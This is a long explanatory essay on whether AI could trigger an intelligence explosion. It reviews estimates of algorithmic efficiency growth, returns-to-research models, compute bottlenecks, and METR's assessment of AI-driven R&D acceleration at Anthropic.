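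*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes a direct test of the same question using SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to satisfy a long list of logical conditions. Researchers ran solvers from 2019 on hardware from about 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s on hardware from 2019. Both combinations solved about the same number of problems, so two decades of better software had helped about as much as two decades of better hardware. Progress varies widely between fields. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites a broad survey which found that close to half of algorithm families had barely improved on very large problems, while about a quarter had doubled their efficiency in less than a year on average.

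Ho and colleagues estimated the rate of algorithmic progress in language models using 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They adjusted the scaling law for prediction error so that each parameter and each token of data counted for more every year, then found the rate of increase that best fit the results. The compute needed to reach a given error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

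Other researchers have since used different data and methods:

- Ho and colleagues used the ability scores from their 2025 study of linked benchmarks.
- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least compute that any model had needed to reach each of several capability levels.
- Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.
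- Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, averaged four earlier estimates, with half the weight on the compute needed to run models instead of training them.
- In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from February 2026, Anson Ho gives a personal best guess that covers all stages of training.

| Estimate | Annual gain in efficiency | Range |
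|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.7-fold | 1.5 to 64 (with later data) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main method | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI | 60-fold | – |
| Mertens and colleagues | About 3.5-fold | – |
| Tadepalli | 2.5-fold | 1.5 to 7.5 |
| Anson Ho's guess for Epoch AI | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

Part of the disagreement comes from having few models at each level of performance. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. Taken literally, that comparison implies that efficiency grows about fivefold a month, or about 240 million-fold (5¹²) a year.

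Statistical models that use more data avoid such results, but they usually assume that all developers are equally efficient at any given time. Mertens and colleagues found that some developers got up to 61 times as much out of their compute as small developers did. Even within one company, after adjusting for release dates, models near the top of the efficiency range were 41 times as efficient as those near the bottom. Some small models also learn by imitating the output of larger ones, a method called distillation, and the usual accounting leaves out the compute used to train the larger model.

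Efficiency has very probably grown severalfold a year. The evidence doesn't support a more precise figure.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

The 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues implies a 22,000-fold gain in about a decade, but nothing in their data shows a gain of even 10,000-fold. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the gains experimentally by replacing modern components of a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with older ones. They then measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same prediction error.

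Most of the changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM (an older type of network), gives a factor of 21.7. But the modern Transformer was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM, so some of the improvements overlapped. Even including published estimates for untested changes, the total gain at this scale was below a factor of 100.

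The gap widened as performance improved. At a lower prediction error, the Transformer was 29 times as efficient as the LSTM. Extending the two curves to the compute typical of notable models in 2023 suggests that replacing the LSTM with an early Transformer increases efficiency by a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and data, as in Chinchilla, multiplies this by 3.7, and the remaining changes multiply it by 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. Most of this gain was available only to developers who could afford large training runs.

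The rate of progress then depends on the old method used for comparison. Suppose a new method is 10 times as efficient as an old one in small training runs and 100 times as efficient in runs a thousand times larger. A developer adopts the new method in small runs, then uses ten times as much compute each year. After three years, the measured advantage over the old method has risen from 10 times to 100 times, more than doubling each year, although nobody has invented anything since the first year. Measured against the new method, progress is zero. Gundlach and colleagues find the same pattern in real designs, where one series of models gains 63% a year against the LSTM and nothing against an ordinary Transformer. Measuring algorithmic efficiency avoids arguments about the unit of capability, but growth can still appear exponential or flat depending on the baseline.

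The figure of 3,360 is uncertain because the researchers extended the LSTM curves to about 100,000 times the compute used in the experiments. They also did not test better training data, which Anson Ho thinks accounts for much of the progress. A tenfold gain each year would imply a million-fold gain over the almost six years between GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, and Ho doubts that their designs differ enough to explain it. Developers now filter their training text heavily and generate some of it for the tasks they care about.

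### Effective compute

*Effective compute* is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a developer uses 10 units of compute and a method three times as efficient as last year's, the effective compute is 30 units, because last year's method would have needed 30 to do as well. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that compute per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year, spending 2.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold. Together they give:

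| Year | Physical compute | Efficiency | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3.75 | 3 | 11 |
| 2 | 14 | 9 | 127 |
| 3 | 53 | 27 | 1,424 |

Sceptics can accept these figures, because Felten already counted better algorithms among the inputs that grow exponentially. The faster algorithms improve, the worse the returns look. Each doubling of training compute alone came with a gain of about 6 points on Epoch AI's capability index. If efficiency also triples every year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year instead of fivefold, and each doubling comes with a gain of only 3.6 points.

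However, efficiency is also an output of AI research, and it has grown exponentially in a natural unit. This growth shows how much less computing power or money a given level of performance takes, not how much intelligence has increased, so it doesn't quite meet Thorstad's challenge. Efficiency is still relevant to an intelligence explosion, and models of one often use it to measure progress.

Physical compute seems to have contributed more than efficiency to the best models. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to training compute. But the compute that major developers needed to reach a modest fixed score fell 50-fold in about two years. The 80% to 90% figure probably exaggerates compute's share of recent progress. In their data, the compute of the top-scoring model rose almost 5,000-fold between 2023 and early 2025, whereas Epoch AI's trend would give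 less than 25-fold. Their starting point was Llama 2 70B, which was well behind GPT-4 at the time.

### The price of a fixed score

Developers often keep their compute secret, but they publish prices. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated what it cost to run each model on a whole test, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. For the models that offered the best value, the price of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 11.7-fold a year on problems in the style of the AIME. The study had only 13 data points for SWE-bench Verified, which are consistent with an annual change anywhere from a 32-fold fall to a rise of almost half.

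Falling prices also reflect cheaper chips and thinner profit margins. To isolate the effect of algorithms, the researchers studied models that anyone can download and run, since competition should keep those margins small. For these models, the price of achieving a given GPQA Diamond score fell 4.6-fold a year. Chips of a given performance became 30% cheaper each year. Removing that effect leaves 4.6 × 0.7, or a 3.2-fold annual gain from algorithms, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8.

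How fast prices fall also depends on the level of performance. Prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found falls of up to 1,000-fold a year, partly because it used the price per token. Newer models reason at greater length and use more tokens, so a lower price per token can overstate the saving.

While the cost of reaching a given score fell, the cost of running the record-setting model rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. If the price per token falls tenfold but a new record takes 100 times as many tokens, the record costs ten times as much. On GPQA Diamond, about half of the measured progress was associated with higher spending per test, which supports the sceptics' view that some of the gains came from rapidly growing inputs. The effect was much smaller in mathematics and coding.

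Prices can also rise without the technology getting worse. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the price of compute rose by 30% over four months in early 2026, after having fallen by about 30% a year. Coding agents may have increased demand faster than chipmakers could add supply.

### Revenue

Revenue is Todd's favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. A developer can train a model to do well on a known test, but it is harder to persuade companies to keep paying for something useless. The combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing at a rate of 8-fold a year.

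This looks like growth faster than exponential, but a change in market share could produce the same pattern. OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's 10-fold. Suppose OpenAI starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while Anthropic starts with 1 and grows 10-fold:

| Year | OpenAI | Anthropic | Total | Growth of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 11 | – |
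| 1 | 35 | 10 | 45 | 4.1-fold |
| 2 | 123 | 100 | 223 | 4.9-fold |
| 3 | 429 | 1,000 | 1,429 | 6.4-fold |

Growth in the total accelerates even though neither company's growth does. Todd recognises this and thinks Anthropic's growth may slow now that it has less market share left to take.

Anthropic's spending suggests that the boom continued. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that the company's compute and infrastructure costs were nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, and that its compute spending is growing fourfold a year. Spending can exceed revenue, though, because investors pay for some of it.

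Revenue is the closest thing to a test of Altman's claim that steady gains in intelligence have rapidly growing value. But revenue growth is a poor guide to growth in capability, because revenue equals the number of customers multiplied by how much each uses and the price they pay. If a developer stopped improving its model but the number of companies using it doubled every year, revenue would still grow exponentially. Conversely, a better model may earn less if competitors offer something similar for almost nothing and force its price down.

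### Cheaper copies and better models

A company that cuts the cost of running a model by 90% can run ten copies for the same money. They can do ten times as much work, but they may all fail at the same problem. Tadepalli notes that a standard economic model of research treats quantity as a substitute for quality, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

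Tadepalli finds this implausible and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much research a unit of compute yields on those tasks. If a model starts writing better code at the same cost, Tadepalli counts that as efficiency because the model could already write code, though most people would call it capability.

Ord's term "labour explosion" rests on a similar distinction, since in the models he describes, the amount of AI labour equals compute multiplied by efficiency. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, he still considers such a model something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent. The best strategy would presumably combine increasing the amount of AI labour with making it more intelligent.

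Forethought points out that developers can also turn efficiency gains into capability gains. After a threefold gain in training efficiency, a developer with 100 units of compute can reproduce last year's model with 33 units, or use all 100 to train a model that would previously have taken 300. OpenAI mostly took the cheaper option when it replaced GPT-3.5 with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

How much better the larger model would be depends on the returns to compute. Under the later scaling laws, tripling compute removes 16% to 18% of the prediction error above the floor. Whether that is a large or small gain in capability again depends on the unit used to measure capability.

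Savings from distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, are harder to convert into greater capability. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance and took about 3% of the compute to train. A developer can use distillation to make a cheaper version of its best model, but imitation alone does not provide a way to surpass that model.

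## Would sublinear gains rule out an intelligence explosion?

Sublinear gains in measured capability would not by themselves rule out an intelligence explosion. An explosion depends on how quickly AI systems can improve their successors, so the sceptics must also assume that machine design follows the same pattern as chess. Felten finds that assumption plausible and works out its consequences.

### Felten's equation

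In his Princeton CITP post, Felten supposes that a machine's performance at designing other machines rises only with the logarithm of its intelligence, as chess ratings did with computing power. If that performance sets the pace of improvement, then

d*I*/d*T* = *k* · log *I*,

where *I* is intelligence, *T* is time and *k* is a constant. Intelligence then grows roughly like *T* log *T*, which Felten calls "barely more than linear".

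One can check this by substitution. With natural logarithms and *k* = 1, *T* · ln *T* grows at a rate of ln *T* + 1. The equation requires a rate of ln(*T* · ln *T*), which equals ln *T* + ln(ln *T*). When *T* is large, ln *T* is by far the largest term in both expressions, so the two rates nearly agree.

Chalmers (2010) assumes much better returns. His proportionality thesis is that a machine's ability to design other machines always increases at least in proportion to its intelligence. If a machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer, its successor will be at least 10% more intelligent than it is. If every generation takes equally long, intelligence grows exponentially.

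Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* offers a more general formula, in which the rate of improvement equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is design effort, adjusted for its quality, and recalcitrance is the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. If optimization power is proportional to the machine's intelligence, *I*, then constant recalcitrance produces exponential growth. In Bostrom's main example, recalcitrance instead falls as 1/*I*, so the rate of improvement is proportional to *I*² and growth is hyperbolic.

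The table compares the three assumptions for a machine that starts with 2 units of intelligence and at first gains 1 unit a year:

| Rate of improvement | Type of growth | First doubling | Ninth doubling | Time to grow 512-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| log₂ *I* (Felten) | Like *T* log *T* | 16 months | 54 years | 125 years |
| *I*/2 (Chalmers) | Exponential | 17 months | 17 months | 12.5 years |
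| *I*²/4 (Bostrom's example) | Hyperbolic | 12 months | 1.4 days | Just under 2 years |

Thorstad objects that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom has good evidence for such growth. Chalmers points to Alan Turing, whose modest advantage in design ability over an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the birth of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, and that many of Turing's contemporaries were cleverer than he was but far worse at designing computers. Both points seem right, but the second also weakens the sceptics' case, because if design ability need not track intelligence, it need not track skill at chess either.

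Bostrom's evidence is Moore's law. He supposes that machines' capacity has doubled every 18 months with roughly constant effort, which would mean that recalcitrance has fallen as capacity has grown. Thorstad answers that research effort on chips rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, and concludes that recalcitrance has been rising. But that conclusion depends on measuring effort per doubling, and Bostrom's formula uses effort per unit. At one doubling every two years, transistor counts grew about three-million-fold in that time, so the effort per additional transistor fell by a factor of more than 100,000. Thorstad's other reply, that transistors are not intelligence, is better. It leaves Bostrom's assumption unsupported, though it doesn't show that Felten's is correct.

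### From test scores to research speed

Felten assumes that research speed rises by equal amounts, as a chess rating does, but it could instead rise by equal percentages, as playing strength does.

Suppose each doubling of compute adds 6 points to a capability index, and every 12 points double the speed of research. Quadrupling the compute then adds 12 points and doubles research speed, so speed grows with the square root of compute. If 6 points were enough to double research speed, it would be proportional to compute, and if 3 points were enough, it would grow with the square of compute. In general,

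research speed ∝ compute^(*a*/*b*),

where *a* is the number of points that a doubling of compute adds and *b* is the number of points that doubles research speed. The index rises with the logarithm of compute in all three cases, so the logarithm settles nothing about research speed.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use Epoch AI's capability index to estimate roughly when AI progress would keep accelerating without more compute or more people. They estimate that doubling compute adds about 4.5 points to the index, and assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds the same. They also assume that efficiency and research effort have grown equally fast, at about threefold a year. On these figures, progress would keep accelerating if each additional point on the index raised research effort by at least 15%.

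So far the gain in research effort seems to be smaller than 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a gain of 15% per point would have raised research effort roughly tenfold between the two. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain from using Claude, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely an overestimate. Even a fourfold gain is only 9% per point. Research effort would then grow with compute to the power of about 0.56, close to the exponent of 0.61 for playing strength in the historical chess data.

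That is a power law, not the logarithm that Felten's equation requires. The exponent is still too small for self-sustaining acceleration, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is rising. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

### Can efficiency gains sustain themselves?

Most recent models of an explosion avoid measuring intelligence and track algorithmic efficiency instead. They borrow from semi-endogenous growth theory, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain how growth continues even though new ideas get harder to find. Its central equation is

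d*A*/d*t* = δ · *L*^λ · *A*^(1−β).

Here *A* is efficiency, *L* is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, and is lower when researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *L* stays fixed and β is positive, the percentage growth rate falls as efficiency rises.

Now suppose that AI systems can do research as well as people. The number of AI researchers is then the available compute *C* multiplied by efficiency, because a system that takes half the compute can run in twice as many copies. Replacing *L* with *C* · *A* gives

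d*A*/d*t* = δ · *C*^λ · *A*^(1+λ−β).

Dividing by *A* shows that the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(λ−β). If compute is fixed, the growth rate rises over time when λ exceeds β and falls when β exceeds λ.

Take λ = 0.6. Doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, which raises their output by 52%. If β is 0.5, the next doubling of efficiency takes 41% more research, so it arrives sooner than the last one did. If β is 0.75, it takes 68% more research and arrives later. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before:

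| Doubling of efficiency | β = 0.5 | β = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 11.2 months | 13.3 months |
| Third | 10.4 months | 14.8 months |
| Fifth | 9.1 months | 18.2 months |
| Tenth | 6.4 months | 30.6 months |
| Twentieth | 3.2 months | 86.5 months |

In the first case, efficiency grows a thousandfold in seven and a half years and goes to infinity after about 15 years. In the second, the thousandfold gain takes almost 17 years and growth keeps slowing. The two cases look similar for the first few doublings, so it would be hard to tell early on which one was happening.

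### Estimates of the returns ratio

The returns ratio, λ/β, is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. It is 1.2 in the first case and 0.8 in the second. Researchers estimate it from historical data by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. For example, the staff of leading AI developers has doubled about every ten months. The ratio would be about 1.7 if efficiency doubled every six months over the same period, and about 0.8 if it doubled every year.

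Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson applied this method to several fields in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They found that efficiency doubled about every 15 months in image recognition, every four to six months in language translation and every four months in Go. For language models, they estimated a doubling time of about eight months from training and under four from prices, and settled on six. They compared such figures with growth in the number of researchers and got a returns ratio between 1 and 4, high enough for growth to accelerate.

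Tadepalli lists this result beside others by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, and by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Ho:

| Estimate | Field | Returns ratio | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several | – | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
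| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Even in chess, the example sceptics favour, the ratio is only slightly below 1, so returns to research were close to self-sustaining although ratings grew linearly. But most of the ranges include 1, so the data don't show whether growth would accelerate.

The growth rate of efficiency is the largest source of doubt. Estimates for language models range from 2.5-fold to 60-fold a year, which would give ratios from 1.1 to 4.8 with Tadepalli's figure for research inputs. The growth of inputs is also uncertain. Tadepalli counts only staff, which has grown about 2.4-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues also count the compute that developers use for experiments, and they estimate that all inputs together have grown about threefold a year. That change alone would lower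 Tadepalli's ratio from 1.07 to about 0.8.

The historical data also come from years when people did the research and compute grew very fast. If some of the efficiency gains came from larger experiments, dividing by the number of researchers overstates their contribution. A ratio above 1 today could also fall later.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, calculate how much progress would speed up if AI systems took over all AI research and the ratio stayed between 1.2 and 1.9. With no other bottlenecks, the pace would increase tenfold within about a year and a half, so a year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

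### Thorstad's other objections

Sublinear growth is one of Thorstad's five objections, and another is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the fish that are easiest to fool are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of pharmaceutical research produced more than 40 drugs that US regulators approved. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. Spending on agricultural research in rich countries rose by more than 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Thorstad argues that AI systems doing research would face the same problem, because it comes from the subject rather than from who studies it.

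Thorstad is probably right, but the semi-endogenous model already includes diminishing returns as β. They prevent acceleration only if they are strong enough to outweigh the growth in the number of AI researchers. In his own example of Moore's law, they were not that strong. Effort rose 18-fold, or about four doublings, while transistor counts doubled more than 21 times, which gives a returns ratio of about 5. A feedback loop through chips would still be slow, because factories take years to build.

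Thorstad also warns of bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process can run arbitrarily fast and the rest can't speed up at all, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. Research is a little more flexible, because people can move to the tasks that machines can't do. In Tadepalli's model, which allows for this, unlimited AI labour could raise research output by at most a factor of about 370 while AI does 90% of research tasks.

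Tadepalli therefore adds a second condition for an explosion: the share of tasks that only people can do must shrink quickly enough. Tadepalli estimates this rate by combining the growth of METR's time horizon with data on how long tasks take people. Each doubling of the horizon would automate about 60% of the remaining work. The estimated ratio for this condition is 3.45, well above 1, but it depends on the assumption that an AI system can do every research task shorter than its horizon.

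Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of values from the plausible ranges, and both conditions held in 49% of them. This figure depends on the ranges and on the model, so it is not the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the weaker of the two conditions in 80% of the draws, so slow gains in efficiency seem more likely to prevent an explosion than slow gains in capability.

Physical limits are Thorstad's fourth concern. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Software must also have a limit, since no algorithm can do useful work with zero compute. Semi-endogenous models contain no such limit. Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that diminishing returns alone can never stop growth in these models, which he calls a by-product of their simple formula. The models therefore cannot predict where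 an explosion would stop. They could still describe its early stages, just as an exponential curve can describe the early growth of a population that later levels off.

Thorstad's remaining objection is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The estimates of the returns ratio are the right kind of evidence, but they are too uncertain to meet that standard. They are also too high to justify his view that it "should be uncontroversial" that the singularity hypothesis is false.

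### Weaker claims that would still matter

In "Rebooting the Singularity", the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson replied to Thorstad and other critics. They distinguish a strong version of the singularity hypothesis from a weak one. They think the arguments for the weak version are considerably more forceful, and they argue that it is nearly as worrying for AI safety. They also defend the strong version with a mathematical model and data on progress in machine learning.

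When β is 0.75, growth slows with every doubling, so it doesn't meet Thorstad's definition of an explosion. A weaker claim could still matter, because the table leaves out the sudden jump in the number of researchers when AI systems first become able to do the work. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's compute could support the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, whereas such companies employ thousands.

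Suppose the research workforce grows a thousandfold. With λ at 0.6, research goes 63 times as fast. A doubling of efficiency that took people 12 months would take AI systems less than six days. The tenth doubling would take 15 days. Efficiency would have grown a thousandfold in a little over three months, even though each doubling took longer than the one before.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu make a related argument about the whole economy in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). In standard models, doubling the number of workers and machines doubles output even with no new ideas, and new ideas raise it further. Growth has not been explosive so far, because a richer economy can add more machines but can't directly add more workers. If AI can replace human labour, the economy can reinvest its output in more AI workers, and these models generally predict explosive growth. Thorstad's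 objections about bottlenecks and physical limits apply to this argument too.

### Are a thousand copies worth a thousand researchers?

All these calculations treat copies of an AI system as additional researchers. Critics reply that copies share the same blind spots, whereas a new colleague brings different training and ideas. Science also advances through disagreement, and a company staffed by copies of one person might have too little of it. Tadepalli similarly worries about treating quantity as a substitute for quality.

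A defender of the assumption can compare copying with hiring. A company that hires a thousand more engineers has to accept weaker and weaker candidates, but a thousand copies of its best engineer would all be equally good. The copies could also study different subjects and develop different interests. A model needs exponentially more compute to raise its score on one test, but this doesn't undermine the assumption, because the copies would be working on many problems at once.

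How much extra copies of an AI researcher add matters a great deal when the returns ratio is close to 1. Suppose the effective number of researchers grows with the number of copies to the power 0.8, so that doubling the copies adds 74% more researchers. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, the effective λ falls to 0.48, which is below β, so growth slows instead of accelerating. Nobody has measured the exponent assumed here to be 0.8 for AI researchers. It could be measured by giving the same research project to 10, 100 and 1,000 copies and comparing the results.

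### Will experiments run short of compute?

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and the tests use compute. If the number of researchers grows a thousandfold while compute stays fixed, each researcher can run only a thousandth as many experiments of a given size. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution σ, which measures how easily careful thought can replace experiments. Economists often write research output *R* as

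*R* = (½ · *C*^ρ + ½ · *L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ,

where *C* is now the compute for experiments and *L* is the number of researchers. The equal weights are only for illustration. With a thousand times as many researchers and the same compute, output rises as follows:

| σ | Increase in research output |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2-fold |
| 1 | 32-fold |
| 2 | 266-fold |

If σ is 0.5, even infinitely many researchers could only double the output. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that if σ is below 1, an explosion with fixed compute requires β to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as research advances. They consider this fairly implausible. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires λ to exceed β, as before.

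Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the amount of compute that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek used per researcher between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in those years. If companies respond by using a lot more compute per researcher, compute and researchers are good substitutes. This method gave a σ of 2.58, high enough for an explosion to be possible.

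They then assumed instead that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models. Those models grew so quickly that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, even though compute became cheaper. Under this assumption, the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

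The data are not enough to choose between the two. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year and final training runs took 10%.

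Forethought suggests that better algorithms could relieve the shortage by reducing the compute each experiment needs. That would work for experiments that only have to meet a fixed standard. But if each experiment has to be nearly as large as the training run for the next model, better algorithms do not increase the number of experiments a developer can run. They make the experiments and the final model more efficient by the same factor, so developers use the gain to train a better model and need equally large experiments to test it.

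AI systems might also learn more from small experiments. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales. But some algorithms help much only in large training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the Transformer. Without more compute, researchers might discover excellent algorithms that they could not yet use. They may also have favoured such algorithms because they expected compute to keep growing, in which case they would find different ones if that growth stopped.

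### Faster than exponential without a singularity

The equations so far treat improvement as continuous, but AI systems improve in steps. Researchers have to design a new system, train it and put it to work before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. He proves that capability can reach infinity at a fixed date only if two conditions hold:

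- the generation times shrink towards zero so quickly that infinitely many cycles fit into a finite period;
- the gains from all the cycles add up to infinity.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case that meets both conditions. Suppose AIs doing computer research double the speed of computers in two years. Running on the new computers, they work twice as fast and achieve the next doubling in one year, then six months, then three, and so on. After four years, they have completed infinitely many doublings.

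Capability cannot become infinite by a finite date (a singularity) if improvement cycles stop getting shorter, even if the gain from each cycle is very large. A machine that starts with a capability of 2 and squares it every three months, about as long as a large training run can take, reaches 65,536 after one year and a 78-digit number after two. This is far faster than exponential growth, but capability is still finite on every date. Conversely, if each cycle takes half as long as the last, even gains of 1, then 1/2, then 1/3 and so on produce a singularity, because their sum is infinite. The total would take more than 12,000 cycles to pass 10, so this singularity would be of only mathematical interest.

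Ord's result weakens the case for a literal singularity, since each cycle of training and testing must take some time, but it does much less to rule out an explosion. Ord thinks AI systems could plausibly shorten the cycle at first, making growth faster than exponential for a while. Once the cycle can't get any shorter, growth would become exponential again, now at machine speed, and then level off as AI systems approach some limit on capability. Even a constant speed-up could be dangerous. If AI made research ten times as fast and the pace never rose again, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress at the old rate.

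## Is AI already speeding up its own improvement?

AI is probably speeding up its own improvement, at least at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributes most of the change to AI. Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

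### What METR found

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark results, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The new pace is about 29 points a year, which implies that the earlier pace was about 15.

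Other reasonable ways of analysing the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says the difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later gains, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Overall, METR would not be surprised if the true figure were close to 1.3 or to 3.

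METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the increase is 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began. It also found that AI cannot yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life", according to the Associated Press report by Chan and Huamani (2026), *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

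### Could more compute explain it?

METR, which had access to Anthropic's data on training compute, is confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration. Growth in compute would have to speed up to cause an acceleration, because compute that multiplies by the same factor every year produces only a steady slope on the index.

Suppose that training compute grows fivefold a year and supplies half of all progress, as Ho and colleagues' estimates imply. For compute alone to double the rate of progress, it would have to contribute roughly three times as many index points a year as before. Because the index rises with the logarithm of compute, annual compute growth would have to go from fivefold to about 125-fold (5³), a change that anyone with access to the company's records would notice.

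A single large step is harder to rule out. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which scored well above the previous trend. Anthropic's estimates at the time depended heavily on which model the new trend line started from. The pace had risen from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year if the line started at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 if it started at the next model, Opus 4.6.

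Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a one-off jump at Mythos followed by progress at the old pace. He argues that the unreleased models in METR's graph rule this out. The LessWrong user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.6 to 1.7 times as steep as before also fits well. These accounts agree about the past year but make different predictions:

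| Account | Pace now compared with before | Points gained over the next year |
|---|---|---|
| One-off jump | 1 | 15 |
| Jump and a steeper slope | 1.6 to 1.7 | About 25 |
| Steeper slope only | 1.9 | 29 |

### Did Anthropic just catch up?

Anthropic's acceleration may instead come from large-scale reasoning training, with the benefit arriving later than it did at OpenAI. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* describes how the industry's best scores began rising faster in 2024, at about the time reasoning models arrived. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that this was really an acceleration of OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Each company's pace therefore roughly doubled once, and nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's doubling, because the agents of 2024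 were not good enough.

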